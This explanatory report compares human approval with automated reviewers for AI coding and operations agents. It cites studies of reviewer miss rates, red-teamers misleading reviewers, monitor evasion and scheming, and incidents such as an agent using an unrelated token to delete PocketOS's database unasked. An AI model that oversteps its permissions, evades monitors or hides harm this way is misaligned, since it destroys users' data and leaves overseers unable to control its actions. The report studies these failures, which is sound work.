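Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to the weakness of manual approval by putting a model in the reviewer's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version of March 2026, which sorts each tool call into one of three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do those that match narrow rules the user has set.
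2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons through the same material before deciding. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second lowers this to 0.4% but lets more dangerous actions through.

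The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and it removes the tool results because attackers hide instructions in them. The classifier therefore lacks some relevant facts. For example, if an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether that job belongs to the user. A separate filter scans incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

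When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After repeated blocks, the software asks the user, or ends the run if the agent is running without a user interface.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the coding agent Codex acts freely inside a sandbox and must request permission to do anything outside it. A second agent grades each request, weighing the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the second agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests.

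### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Anthropic tested the March version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached during its employees' work. The classifier missed 17%, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and a model may well miss more of that. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, the classifier missed 5.7%.

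In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated that as consent to overwrite the shared history.

Anthropic later strengthened auto mode with help from Apollo Research, which built synthetic attacks to defeat it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The firm Trajectory Labs separately tested hidden instructions against Claude models running in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness.

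OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic attacks through hidden instructions. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. They also report that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, misled the reviewer into approving commands.

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates when they tested vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 server and code maintenance tasks that left the permitted targets unclear. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent edited project files to make the changes. The classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that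 did reach it. Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

Vague requests may explain most of these failures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of projects, meaning only the user's own files but not saying so. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and put the same actions to the reviewers again:

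| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% | 37% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures are based on only 24 forbidden actions, and when Yang and colleagues repeated the original test, the 54% became 67%. The pattern is still strong. With the original requests, none of the three reviewers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Stating the rule fixed this, but switching to a stronger reviewing model did not. When the agents reran the tasks from the start with the rules included, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

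Some errors remained even with clear rules. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it considered the effect small or reversible. People affected by such an action, such as a colleague whose files were deleted, might disagree with that assessment.

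Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning in adversarial tests.

### Whether an automated reviewer counts as human supervision

There is a case for counting a model's review as supervision. If the aim is to stop harmful actions, a model that blocks 89% of them supervises better than a person who blocks 14%, and it seems perverse to record a switch from the person to the model as a loss of oversight. People also still supervise indirectly, as a manager does by setting a spending policy for a clerk to enforce. They write the rules that the model applies, decide which services it should trust, and are notified when the agent keeps running into blocks.

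The comparison with a clerk also exposes a weakness in the argument. A clerk can notice that a permitted payment looks odd, ask a colleague about it, and answer for the decision afterwards. When an automated reviewer approves an action, no person knows the action took place. The user who wanted only personal files deleted knew whose files they were, but the model did not. A prompt naming the owner would have given the user a chance to object, though the user might not have read it.

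An agent and its reviewer may also make the same errors. Claude models review Claude's actions, and OpenAI's models review those of Codex, so a blind spot in a company's training could affect both. Human reviewers, even tired ones, make somewhat different mistakes from one another. Scheming is the failure that matters most for a loss of control, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against it. A scheming model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

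The companies' own wording supports keeping the two separate. OpenAI's title describes review "without synchronous human oversight", and Anthropic's documentation says that the classifier "reviews actions instead of you". In March, Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been carefully approving each action.

It makes sense to report two numbers. The first is the unchecked share, 1 − s·d, which should count only human reviews as checks because it measures how much depends on people. The second is the share of harmful actions that neither a person nor a model stops. For the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, moving from manual approval to auto mode raises the first number from 86.4% to 100% and lowers the second from 86.4% to 11%. A setting can therefore become safer against ordinary mistakes while people see less of what the agent is doing.

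### What research on automation predicts

Psychologists and engineers studied people who monitor machines long before AI agents existed. Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem of supervising automation to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". An automated system takes over the routine work and leaves a person to handle the rare failure, but the routine work was what kept that person skilled and aware of the situation. A more reliable machine therefore leaves its supervisor less prepared when it does fail.

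Later research separated several effects. Complacency is the drop in monitoring that follows a long run of good performance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People who have been "out of the loop" also need time to understand what a system is doing before they can correct it. All of these can affect an agent's user, who usually has other work to do at the same time.

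Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents weaken human review further, because they produce more intermediate steps than anyone can read and because heavy use erodes the judgement that review requires. They add that if developers train agents on user approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose proposals are easy to approve without scrutiny. This feedback loop is plausible, but so far it is a prediction. The evidence that heavy use erodes judgement also relies on self-reports and early studies.

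One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. Dissanayake and colleagues' results don't clearly support either side. Frequent users of agents were no better than occasional users at finding silent defects, which is some evidence against adaptation, but they were no worse either.

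That study also suggests that a visible failure makes reviewers more alert only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and a visible failure made no difference to the catch rate over the whole session. Still, if one correct task is enough to undo the effect, an occasional incident will not keep reviewers alert for long.

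Regular feedback might help reviewers catch more errors. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed after the first half of the session, and the share of defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the gain. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from a quick approval.

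If a company plants 100 such errors and its reviewers catch 14, it can estimate d at roughly 9% to 22%, which is precise enough to show that the approval step catches few errors. But planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and reviewers who know about the planted errors may look for those and overlook the rest.

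## Coding agents

Software engineering makes up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and researchers know more about how people supervise coding agents than about how they supervise any other kind of agent. A code change normally passes several checks before it reaches users, and automated reviewers now do a growing share of those checks. Whether that matters depends on which harms the remaining human checks can catch.

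### From the first command to the release

For example, an agent fixing a double-charging bug in an online shop runs commands and edits files in its own copy of the shop's code. When the fix is ready, the agent opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the shared code and shows reviewers which lines would change. Automated tests run on the proposal. Someone merges it, and a release delivers the new version to customers, often to a small group at first.

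| Point | Where a person may look | Is the action consequential? | Can version history undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | A permission prompt, or the screen while the agent works | Usually not, but yes if it sends data out, deletes unsaved work or changes other systems | Only for files that someone has committed |
| Proposed change | The developer who ran the agent, then perhaps a colleague | No, unless it exposes a secret | Yes |
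| Tests | Whoever reads the results | No, if they run on a separate system | Nothing to undo |
| Merge | Whoever approves the pull request | Only if a release follows automatically | Usually, unless others have built on it |
| Release | Whoever approves it or watches the first users | Yes | The code, but not its effects |

Version history stores what developers have committed, meaning saved as a recorded version. If the fix is wrong, the shop can restore the old code within minutes, but it still has to refund customers who were overcharged in the meantime. Version history also cannot restore a file that nobody committed. Such a file is the developer's data even when it is in the agent's working folder, so deleting it counts as a consequential action.

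A coding agent may run hundreds of commands for each release, and most need no review, but the ones that do are hard to spot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent running a routine build command on a project that depends on a malicious package. The package's script reads the developer's access key and changes the command-line settings, and neither action appears in the pull request.

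### How often coding agents stop for a person

In early 2026, according to the same paper, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked by default before editing a project file, while Codex, Cursor and OpenCode did not. These defaults apply only to each product's built-in editing tools. An agent can make the same edit with a shell command, which falls under separate rules, and this gap contributed to 77 of the paper's 290 reports of file misuse.

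Anthropic found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they go from using full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions to over 40%, and from interrupting 5% of turns to about 9%. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked before each action by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a setting they disliked.

The extra interruptions make up for only part of the lost approvals. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. People also don't usually interrupt to prevent harm. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

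According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off by June 2026. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 40% for auto-approval, because it averages over all users and counts only how a session begins. Among users, 62% had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Users can keep some prompts because, according to Anthropic's documentation, explicit "ask" and "deny" rules take effect before an action reaches the automated reviewer.

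Some users still review individual actions. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who goes back to checking each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro runs three or four sessions in parallel on auto mode but reads every comment before Claude posts it on a colleague's pull request. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they probably supervise more thoughtfully than most.

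Cursor, another widely used coding tool, has a similar system called Auto-review, which is now the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Most actions never reach the reviewing model, because they run in a sandbox or are on a list of permitted commands. The model blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and when it does, the agent often finds another way without asking the user.

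The 7% can't be compared with Claude Code's figures or converted into actions per review, because a chat may contain two actions or two hundred, and a single interruption in a long chat leaves nearly all of it unreviewed.

Averages for a whole product may also hide large differences in how closely its users supervise it, even when they use it for the same job. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

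### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of Codex comes closest to a complete count. Of its 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven, and only three reached a person.

That makes 720/3 = 240 requests per human stop, compared with one under manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues report a similar figure of about 200 times fewer stops for internal use generally. They note that the ratios depend on the work and on how a team sets up the sandbox.

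Not all of these 240 requests are for consequential actions. Codex's default sandbox blocks network access and limits where the agent can write, so many harmless actions need permission too. Trębacz and colleagues mention simple Python scripts and a command that fetches Google's home page. A request to fetch a public page, which changes nothing, counts the same as a request to upload a customer list to a website, which can do permanent harm.

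Actions inside the sandbox can also be consequential. The agent can overwrite a developer's uncommitted work in a folder where it has permission to write. It can also write harmful code that does nothing until somebody merges and releases it. The automated reviewer checks neither action, because it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox.

OpenAI did not publish the share of approved requests that were consequential. The table shows how human supervision per consequential action varies with that share, assuming that all three actions that reached a person were consequential and that the person approved them. The table excludes consequential actions inside the sandbox and the safer alternatives that Codex found after the other four refusals.

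| Consequential share of the 713 approved requests | Consequential actions carried out | Actions per review | Review coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3.4 | 30% |
| 10% | 74 | 25 | 4% |
| 100% | 716 | 239 | 0.4% |

Anthropic's study gives a rough idea of which row is most realistic. Anthropic classed 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, which would be 80 of 10,000 actions. If all 80 had to leave the sandbox, they would make up 11% of the 720 requests, close to the middle row. The two companies' customers do different work, and many of Anthropic's irreversible calls were probably emails, which coding agents seldom send. Still, about 25 consequential actions per review is a better guess for Codex than 240. Under manual approval, every row would show 1 consequential action per review, before allowing for approval fatigue.

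### Who reads the finished code

Human review of finished code is more common than approval of single actions, but estimates of how common it is vary widely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked agent-written pull requests in public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the pull requests that people merged had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. Apparently developers were at first willing to merge agents' work unread and then became more careful.

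*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but AI agents alone carried out 58% of those reviews. So only about 30% of all agent-written pull requests had a recorded review involving a person, and about a quarter of the human comments were commands to steer an agent.

Several differences could explain the gap. Agarwal and colleagues' figure covers only merged changes, while the other includes proposals that nobody accepted. A developer may also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent-written pull requests by hand and found that 79% showed no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. For OpenAI's Codex, only one of 167 pull requests showed either. Some of these changes were surely fine as they stood, but the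 records don't show whether anyone read them carefully before merging.

Whether agents' code appears to get more or less independent review than human code also depends on whether researchers count the developer who set the agent to work as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of cases, that developer was the only person who examined the agent's pull request, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. The developer counts when measuring coverage, because he or she can still stop the change. But someone who asked for a feature and wants it finished may be a less critical reader than a colleague.

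Requiring a third party's approval substantially limits which agent-written changes get merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests meant to make software faster in five projects, where nearly all the agent-written ones came from the coding agent Devin. Third parties approved 35% of the agents' proposals and 53% of the human ones. Without such approval, people merged only 12% of the agents' proposals but 61% of the human ones, mostly because human authors merged their own work. Agents in these projects usually could not merge theirs. Reviewers also seem to work harder on AI-written code when they engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

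AI reviewers are changing what human approval involves. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 public projects that had adopted AI reviewers, regardless of who wrote the code. In 75% to 95% of the reviews that agents began or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the code and a person then added one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change, which would appear in a log as reviewed by a human.

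In two of the three groups of projects that Zhong and colleagues identified, these reviews were faster than human-only reviews. They were not better by the study's measure, which counts warning signs in the review process. Between 69% and 76% of human-only reviews had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of most kinds of review involving AI. This is weak evidence that AI reviewers miss more bugs, because the study did not count missed bugs and most of the difference comes from one warning sign, which is triggered when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that sends everything to one AI reviewer will trigger it almost automatically.

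*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Many of the AI comments were of little use, which may have led contributors to abandon their pull requests. In public projects, then, most changes still need a person to accept them, even if that person increasingly relies on AI review of the code.

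### Meta's automated approvals

Meta lets some changes into its shared code without any human review. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the company's developers were producing 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents, and that reviewers were falling behind. Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time the paper appeared. People wrote some of these changes.

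For a change written by an AI tool, RADAR works in steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting controls, and tools without a good safety record.
2. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the tool, the change must fall within the safest 20% or 50%.
3. A language model reads the code and must be highly confident that every part of it is safe.
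4. If the change passes, it waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it, and then merges automatically.

The waiting period gives people a chance to review the change, but Adams and colleagues do not report how often anyone does.

Changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers had to reverse them a third as often. These results don't show that removing human review was harmless, because RADAR selects changes that were already the safest. At one setting Adams and colleagues describe, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so the flagged changes would cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest, regardless of who reviewed either group. RADAR also applies several other filters.

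Meta could measure the effect of human review by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results. Until it does, the evidence shows only that a company with good tests and a good risk model can find a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble. Adams and colleagues warn that the approach may not work as well where testing is less reliable.

Meta also checks code after the merge. It normally releases new code in stages, watches for problems and can quickly return to the old version. A staged release can catch a fault that no reviewer noticed, such as a slow page or a failed payment. It is less likely to reveal a data leak that doesn't break anything.

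### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

People can also remove checks with a line of text. Many agents load "skills", files of reusable instructions for a particular job, which developers copy from one another. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analysed 1.53 million English-language skill files from GitHub in October 2026. About 5.8% of them, roughly 88,000 files, contained an instruction that loosens human oversight.

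The most common kind of instruction that loosens oversight tells the agent to run a command with a flag that suppresses the command's questions. Others tell the agent to proceed without asking the user, to keep going until the job is done, or to skip the automatic checks that run when it commits code. About 70% of these instructions apply in every situation, rather than only in, for example, a test environment. Most are not malicious, and the people who wrote them probably just wanted a job to run without stopping. Instructions that tighten oversight are more common, appearing in 16.9% of files.

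The effect of an instruction that loosens approval checks depends on what enforces them. If the software around the model blocks a command until the user clicks "approve", a line in a skill file cannot give that approval, though it may steer the agent towards a command that doesn't need it. If the agent asks for approval only because another instruction tells it to, the line can stop it from asking at all. Checks that exist only as text are therefore weak evidence that a person reviews an action.

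Instructions that loosen oversight are more common in files that can do more harm. Among files with the same amount of language about oversight, those that run shell code, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such an instruction. About 12,500 files combined a loosening instruction with administrator rights, destructive commands or code run straight from the internet.

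Sanko and Tian counted files, and nobody knows how often agents load them or how many consequential actions follow. Their classifier also makes mistakes, but it misses enough loosening instructions that 5.8% is more likely too low than too high. Existing security scanners caught at most 46% of the loosening instructions because they look for attacks, and telling an agent not to ask usually isn't an attack. The problem may be easier to correct than to detect. Files with loosening instructions fall into families of similar files, and 2.4% of those families account for half of all copies, so edits to a few popular originals could reach many users.

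### What has gone wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the best picture of the damage coding agents do on developers' own machines. Of its 290 public reports, 207 described confirmed harm or a working attack. Agents mostly overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and in 17% of cases they leaked secrets such as passwords. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted the whole project. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" is command-line shorthand for that directory.

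Version history helped less than developers might expect. Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 31% were easy to fix, for instance by restoring a committed version, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved at least some permanent loss. About 42% of cases involved harm outside the project folder, which version history usually doesn't cover. Agents can also damage the history itself. Anthropic's list of its own internal incidents includes deleted branches (separate lines of versions) on a shared server.

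Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% found out only later. In another 8% of cases, typically credential leaks, the person affected never noticed and security researchers reported the problem. Users could not rely on the agent to warn them, since in 68% of cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they quickly restored, so permanent losses are probably overrepresented in these reports. The reports give no rate of harm per action, but they show that serious harm can happen at the first stage of a code change, before there is finished code to review.

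### Do later checks make up for missing prompts?

Developers who switch off prompts often reply that they review the code anyway, and for faults in the code this is a strong argument. Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands at the prompt, while the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied found and fixed 39% of hidden faults in finished code. A reviewer of finished code can also run it, test it and spend an hour on it. The pull request, the tests and a staged release can each still catch a bug in the shop's payment code that gets past the prompts.

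The argument fails for harm that leaves no trace in the code. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions, half of which would show up in the finished code, and people review everything. With the two catch rates above, and assuming that the two checks make independent mistakes, the expected number of harmful actions stopped is as follows:

| Human checks in place | Stopped, of 50 visible in the code | Stopped, of 50 not visible | Total |
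|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and code review | 23.6 | 6.8 | 30.4 |
| Code review only | 19.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
| Prompts only | 6.8 | 6.8 | 13.6 |

Code review does more good overall than prompts, but it stops none of the actions that reviewers can't see. The even split between visible and invisible actions is an assumption, and both catch rates come from artificial tasks. Different numbers would change the totals, but review would still stop none of the invisible actions.

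Logs could cover part of the gap by showing which files an agent read and where it sent data. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, while 56% inspected the code changes. Practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise understood their agents mostly through what they could see and review, and were much less sure what the agents did with data out of view.

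Developers who review code carefully don't seem to review agents' actions more carefully. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions less carefully, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who did not). This may be because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

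The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample is not representative of developers in general. Wu and colleagues also discarded more than half of the submissions, many because the respondents had answered suspiciously fast. But developers have little reason to exaggerate how often they approve things without reading them, so the true share may well be higher. One encouraging exception was that people who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without reading them, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

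Automated reviewers catch some harm that code review cannot, but they do not restore human supervision, which remains uneven. In public projects, people looked at roughly 86% of the agent-written changes merged by early 2026, counting the developer who ran the agent. On a product with automated review, a person may see only a few per cent of the commands with effects outside the code before they run.

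## Infrastructure operations

Agents that run live systems restart servers, change network routes, repair databases and respond to security alerts. Their commands take effect at once, whereas a code change usually goes through tests and review before customers depend on it. Whether a person sees a command before it runs depends largely on which product a company uses and whether anyone has changed its default settings.

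### Fixed automation and agents that choose a remedy

Most automation in data centres follows fixed rules. Autoscaling adds servers when traffic passes a set level, and failover moves work to a spare machine when another breaks. Nobody approves each action, but engineers can test them beforehand because the same signal should produce the same response.

An agent chooses a remedy for each fault. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after systems on the company's Azure cloud, may restart a service after investigating one fault and add capacity after investigating another. Microsoft contrasts it with scripts that run the same action whatever the context. The agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, so engineers cannot test all its possible responses in advance.

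Google has let an AI system run the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every five minutes the system picks new settings, and a local controller checks them against safety limits before applying them. The system therefore makes 288 sets of adjustments a day without human approval. Few of them would count as consequential, since operators can restore the earlier settings and a slightly warmer room does no lasting harm. An adjustment would be consequential if it could overheat the servers before anyone noticed.

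A good reason to let agents respond to security alerts on their own is that an intruder can copy data before anyone reads the alert. But an agent that cuts off the wrong server takes a working service offline, and intruders can plant text for the agent to read. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for customers, addresses the risk of planted text. It advises having fixed rules make the final decision about which actions need approval, rather than relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted material.

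### From proposing a fix to reporting it afterwards

Operations agents work in several modes, which differ in how much chance a person has to prevent a mistake:

| Mode | What the agent does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Investigates and recommends | Makes any change personally |
| Code change | Writes the fix as a pull request | Reviews it before it reaches the live system |
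| Approval | Proposes an action and waits | Approves or refuses it |
| Notification | Acts and alerts an operator | Tries to undo the action |
| Autonomous | Acts and records the result | Reads the report later |

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends choosing among the last three modes by risk. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. For the code-change mode, AWS describes a setup in which its coding agent, Kiro, writes the fix, a developer approves the pull request, and a separate system applies it. This is slower, but the developer can see exactly what will change.

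Companies can weaken the approval mode with standing permissions. AWS's security guidance allows these for routine work if each one covers a specific command or resource. It says companies should never approve all future operations of a type without limits, because this effectively removes human oversight of those operations.

### What the cloud providers' agents do by default

In October 2025, Microsoft said that by default the Azure SRE Agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. By late 2026 the defaults were more permissive. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent still starts in Review mode, in which an administrator must approve each change to Azure infrastructure. But that mode applies only where no other mode is set, and incident response plans and scheduled tasks both default to Autonomous. Unless a team changes the default in its incident plan,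 the agent acts without waiting for approval and then reports what it did.

Microsoft recommends Review mode for security alerts and for incidents on live systems, but customers have to change the default to follow that advice. Even Review mode does not cover emails or posts to the chat service Teams unless the customer adds separate rules. There is some protection when an agent runs autonomously, because it must ask a user for temporary access if it lacks permission for a change, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*.

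Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switching to Autonomous the kinds that the team always approves. Consistent approval is weak evidence of safety. If one proposal in 200 is harmful and a team sees 50 in that time, it has a 78% chance of seeing no harmful ones. A tired administrator may also approve a harmful proposal, and the record will still show consistent approval.

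AWS has been more cautious. Its Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, gained the ability to change customers' resources only on 25 August 2026, and according to AWS's *What's new*, this ability is off by default. Once a customer turns it on, the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and how to reverse it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". The logs record who approved each action.

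Takayama (2026) tested the feature on two deliberately broken systems in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. In one, Takayama had removed a rule that let an application reach its database. The agent worked out a fix, but AWS's software blocked it because the operation was not on a list of supported actions. In the other, the agent asked to restore a missing network route, Takayama clicked "Approve", and the application recovered. The agent's temporary credentials allow only the operation that the person has approved. According to AWS documentation quoted by Takayama, the agent will not delete resources such as databases even with approval, so the operator has to delete them personally.

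The two products can therefore produce opposite results for the same work, before allowing for how much reviewers miss:

| Configuration | Actions per review | Review coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent, default | No changes carried out | Not applicable |
| AWS Ops Agent, changes turned on | 1 | 100% |
| Azure incident plan set to Review | 1 for infrastructure changes | 100% of infrastructure changes |
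| Azure incident plan, default | Undefined, as there are no reviews | 0%, unless someone reads the report in time to undo the action |

Neither company appears to have published how many fixes its customers' agents apply without approval. The closest figures are from Amazon's own advertising business, where AWS says nine teams used the agent on live systems in April and May 2026. An automated diagnosis was produced for 86% of their tickets, and the time to resolve a problem fell by 33% while the number of incidents stayed stable. The business has since begun experimenting with agents that use these diagnoses to propose and ship fixes autonomously. Faster diagnosis makes human approval a larger share of the remaining delay, which gives companies a reason to remove the approval step.

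### How agents deleted three live databases

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, gives the most detailed account of an agent destroying live infrastructure, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. In February 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website onto AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. The damage came about in five steps:

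1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare the two.
3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
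4. The agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy", because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical, and Grigorev let it run.
5. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

AWS staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held more than 1.9 million rows. A person had been watching throughout and had stopped an earlier mistake, but could not tell from the words "terraform destroy" what the command would delete. Terraform normally lists the resources and waits for a "yes", a step that automatic approval skips. Grigorev later blamed over-reliance on the agent and now reviews every plan and runs every command by hand, according to Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

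In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had requested or approved it.

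The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt some of the missing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users already had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process made it hard to tell which one to choose.

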